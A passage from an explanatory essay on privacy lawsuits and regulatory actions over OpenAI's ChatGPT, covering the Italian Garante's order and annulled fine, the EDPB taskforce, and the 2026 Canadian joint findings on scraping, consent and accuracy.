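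In September 2026 two ChatGPT users also filed a proposed class action over the reviewers Cox described. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI's answer is not publicly known. In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented to its terms and privacy policy, in which it tells users that it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

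That defence would be stronger if OpenAI had said more plainly who reads the chats. Cornelißen searched its European privacy policy and its article on model training on 15 September 2026 and found no explicit statement that people do. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it told users, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out. The help page now mentions human access, but few people read it before telling a chatbot about their private lives. OpenAI had also agreed with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to publish a blog post telling Canadians that it may review their conversations. Gal raised part of this issue when he objected to disclosure without notice, but he was thinking of companies receiving data and never mentioned people reading it.

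Two further suits concern the collection and use of chats. One, from October 2026, alleges that OpenAI trained its models on sensitive data from millions of children without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. According to PPC Land, a Californian who had asked ChatGPT about health and money filed the other, *Couture v. OpenAI Global*, in May 2026. She accuses OpenAI of placing code from Meta and Google on its website that sent them users' conversation topics and email addresses. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, topics such as a pending divorce could have reached two advertising companies while the user was still typing, which is close to Gal's worry about browsing records and unnamed third parties.

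## What regulators and courts decided

On 30 March 2023, seven weeks after Gal's essay appeared, Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there. The Garante's president issued the order alone because he considered it urgent. The other members ratified it in April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

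### The emergency order and its conditions

The Garante had four grounds, which it repeats in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had not properly informed its users, or others whose data it had collected. It had no apparent lawful basis for training on the data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

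Gal had complained about missing consent and false information, but he had not mentioned children. Nothing shows that his essay prompted the order. The Garante opened its investigation after press reports about the bug of 20 March that had exposed chat titles. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) says only that the order followed "vast media coverage" of ChatGPT. Gal's essay was a small part of that coverage, and the Garante does not mention it in its 2024 decision. European data protection lawyers already knew about the problem, and OpenAI's own lawyers had begun documenting a lawful basis on 11 January, four weeks before he published.

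On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models and place it where people would see it before signing up. It had to let non-users object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. It had to start asking Italian users their age at once and introduce a system to verify their ages by 30 September. It also had to run a publicity campaign, agreed with the Garante, to tell Italians that it had probably collected their data.

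The Garante was less strict than Gal about consent. It told OpenAI to stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to rely instead on either consent or legitimate interests. In its notice of 12 April, *ChatGPT*, the Garante reserved the right to review that choice.

OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis. On 28 April it wrote that it had met the conditions due that month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy around then. It could offer people who wanted false statements corrected only a form, an email address and a promise of further research. It later hired the company Yoti to check Italian users' ages by estimating them from a selfie, scanning an identity document or making a small temporary charge to a credit card.

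OpenAI told the Garante that users, unlike non-users, could opt out of training even before the authority intervened. They could write to customer support from the start, or use an online form from February 2023, but the opt-out covered only their own chats.

### The €15 million fine

The Garante brought formal charges against OpenAI on 26 January 2024 and fined it €15 million on 2 November, about 1.58 per cent of the company's 2023 worldwide turnover of $1.03 billion. Gal had quoted a forecast that OpenAI's turnover would reach $1 billion by 2024, a level it passed in 2023.

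The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for three linked violations involving the lawful basis, the information OpenAI gave people and the missing age checks. On the lawful basis, the Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen *any* basis before launching ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company completed the first draft of its legitimate-interests assessment on 24 February 2023, nearly three months later. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) describes the €9 million as a penalty for processing personal data unlawfully, which is broader than the Garante's finding on the lawful basis.

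OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had begun as a research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans had discovered it and started using it as a service. The Garante reasonably rejected this argument because OpenAI had put a free service online for the whole world, including Europe. But it did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the scraping, and sent that question to the Irish authority. The Garante had therefore not ruled on whether training without consent was the "clear violation" Gal described, even before a court annulled the fine.

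The Garante's finding on transparency was closer to Gal's argument. OpenAI's March 2023 privacy policy was available only in English and contained no information for non-users about training. For users, it said that OpenAI might use their data to "improve" its services, which the Garante thought too vague to make clear that their chats could train a model. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 blog posts, papers and other documents it had published since 2016. The Garante answered that ordinary people had no reason to read them. It added, in a legal version of Gal's point about context, that non-users had practically no expectation that anyone would use their data in this way.

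A further €320,000 was for failing to report the March bug, which may have exposed the data of 440 Italian users. OpenAI had reported the bug to the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, assuming that it would tell the other authorities, but OpenAI did not set up its Irish subsidiary until the next day. Gal had not discussed the duty to report a breach.

The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, was for how OpenAI handled the publicity campaign. OpenAI had placed an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica* and bought space in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The campaign mattered because it was the only practical way to reach people who had never used ChatGPT and did not know they could object. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

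### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Rome's court of first instance, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision. The court ruled on only one of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante had no jurisdiction, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

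The ruling depends on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, under which the national authority where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead on the company's cross-border processing.

| Date | Event | Who had jurisdiction, according to the court |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT with no EU establishment | Each national authority, for its own country |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms its Irish subsidiary | No change |
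| 26 January 2024 | The Garante brings charges | The Garante, for Italy |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's single EU establishment | The Irish authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI | The Irish authority |

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the EDPB, which isn't binding but is influential. In the EDPB's view, a pending case passes to the new lead authority if the change occurs before a final decision. The Garante had therefore started its case lawfully but lost jurisdiction over it 20 days later.

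The Garante argued that the EDPB's opinion covered only continuing violations. It had sent those to Ireland, including the question of ChatGPT's accuracy, and kept the ones it considered finished, such as the failure to report the bug. The court replied that, according to the EDPB, the issue arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which does not exclude others. It also objected that under the Garante's test, a judge would have to examine the violations before knowing which authority could rule on them, and one case would be split between two countries. Other European authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

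Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, criticise the ruling in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They argue that Ireland's jurisdiction comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist until after the company's conduct at launch was over. If so, perhaps neither Italy nor Ireland can punish that conduct. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. They say every pending case would collapse if DeepSeek had an establishment recognised a month before one of those authorities fined it. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question.

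Christakis and Monga are a little unfair when they write that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing violations "without examining it", because the court gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction. The EDPB also wrote that a transferred case *continues* before the new authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not consider earlier conduct. But the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct from 2022, and until someone does, the gap they describe is a real possibility. The gap would mostly affect fines. The GDPR still lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures, and an emergency order led to the changes to ChatGPT in 2023.

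The Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court as of early June 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). No appeal has been reported.

### The rest of Europe

In spring 2023, authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), neither they nor the Irish authority had published a final decision on the launch period by March 2026. It is unclear what the Irish authority has done with the files it received, and its critics expect little from it. noyb says that only 0.6 per cent of the fines Ireland has issued have been collected, though PPC Land notes that companies are still fighting many of them in court.

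The taskforce published only preliminary views, in May 2024. It accepted that OpenAI trains its models to produce text and not necessarily to give correct information. But it said that users are likely to believe the answers, so OpenAI must explain how unreliable they can be, and that a warning does not release the company from the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate. These views give some support to Gal's complaint about false information, but they are not a ruling.

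The Cross-Border Data Forum also credits the Italian order with getting OpenAI to introduce its notice, opt-out and age checks within weeks, which a fine might not have achieved. European regulators and courts have therefore changed how OpenAI treats personal data, but they have not established whether its original training was lawful.

### The Canadian findings

Canadian regulators did answer that question under their own laws. The federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings on 6 May 2026, summarised in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. They relied on OpenAI's written submissions, interviews with its employees, its internal evaluation results, and their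 own tests of the models.

All four regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose. Gal had not denied this, but he was more suspicious of what a profit-seeking company would do with it. But the pages OpenAI scraped, which supplied almost all of the pre-training data, included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health, their politics and their children. OpenAI had filtered out too little of this material, and the regulators found the collection too broad to be appropriate.

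**Consent for scraping.** OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent. The federal, British Columbian and Alberta regulators disagreed, because Canadian law generally requires express consent for sensitive information and for uses people would not expect. They also found that most of what OpenAI scraped was publicly accessible but not "publicly available", a narrow legal category that needs no consent. This finding is the strongest official support for Gal's argument that public data can still be private. Quebec's regulator concluded only that OpenAI had not adequately documented how it informed people or, where necessary, obtained their consent.

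**Conversations.** The regulators considered training on filtered chats proportionate, but the same three found that OpenAI should have asked for express consent, partly because many users did not realise that human trainers might read what they wrote. Quebec's regulator thought OpenAI had told people with an account or the mobile app enough, but not people using the free website. It also found that training on chats should have been off by default.

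**Accuracy.** OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had never assessed how accurate they were about individuals. In their own tests, the regulators found that warnings about errors were not prominent and that GPT-3.5 gave no sources a user could check. They quoted an OpenAI cofounder's recollection that the company's biggest worry before launch was that the model "likes to fabricate things". OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway because, on limited evidence, it seemed somewhat more factual than other models. Gal had written that ChatGPT regularly got things wrong. The regulators did not measure how often it was wrong about real people, but they confirmed that OpenAI did not know.

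All four regulators found OpenAI's procedures for accessing and deleting personal data inadequate. Users who downloaded their data got files that were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. Someone with a common name who asked about the training data might learn only whether that name appeared in it. OpenAI also had no schedule for deleting the scraped text. Gal's claim that OpenAI had no such procedures was out of date by then, but the ones it had added did not satisfy the law.

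OpenAI disagreed with most of this and maintained that it had largely complied, but it pointed to changes it had made during the investigation. It had retired both models, started masking personal details before training, and added a web search that lets users check ChatGPT's sources.

OpenAI also made new commitments. By early August 2026, it was to warn people using ChatGPT without an account that it may review their chats and train on them, and to explain more plainly where its training data comes from. By early November, it was to make data downloads easier to read and to test a safeguard that stops ChatGPT from giving the names and birth dates of public figures' children. It must report to the regulators every quarter until it has met all its commitments.

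### Why the four regulators disagreed

The federal commissioner declared the complaints "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but the matter is settled if it keeps its promises. The commissioner gave three reasons for interpreting the federal act flexibly: the masking tool would greatly reduce the personal information in future training data, OpenAI had stopped using the old models, and the public now knows more about how companies train AI.

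That last reason is the weakest, because expecting companies to scrape your posts is not the same as agreeing to it. If awareness were enough, a company could make an unexpected practice acceptable by continuing it until everyone had heard of it.

The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta concluded that they could not be as flexible, because their provinces have more specific consent rules. They found that OpenAI built its models on scraped data for which it "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent". Better filters and clearer notices do not fix this. Taken literally, the finding could apply to almost any large language model trained on the open web. But the two regulators announced no ban or fine, and joined the others in monitoring whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

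Quebec's regulator considered the findings about purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but those about consent and retention unresolved. It made further recommendations on consent and retention, and may still investigate again or issue orders.
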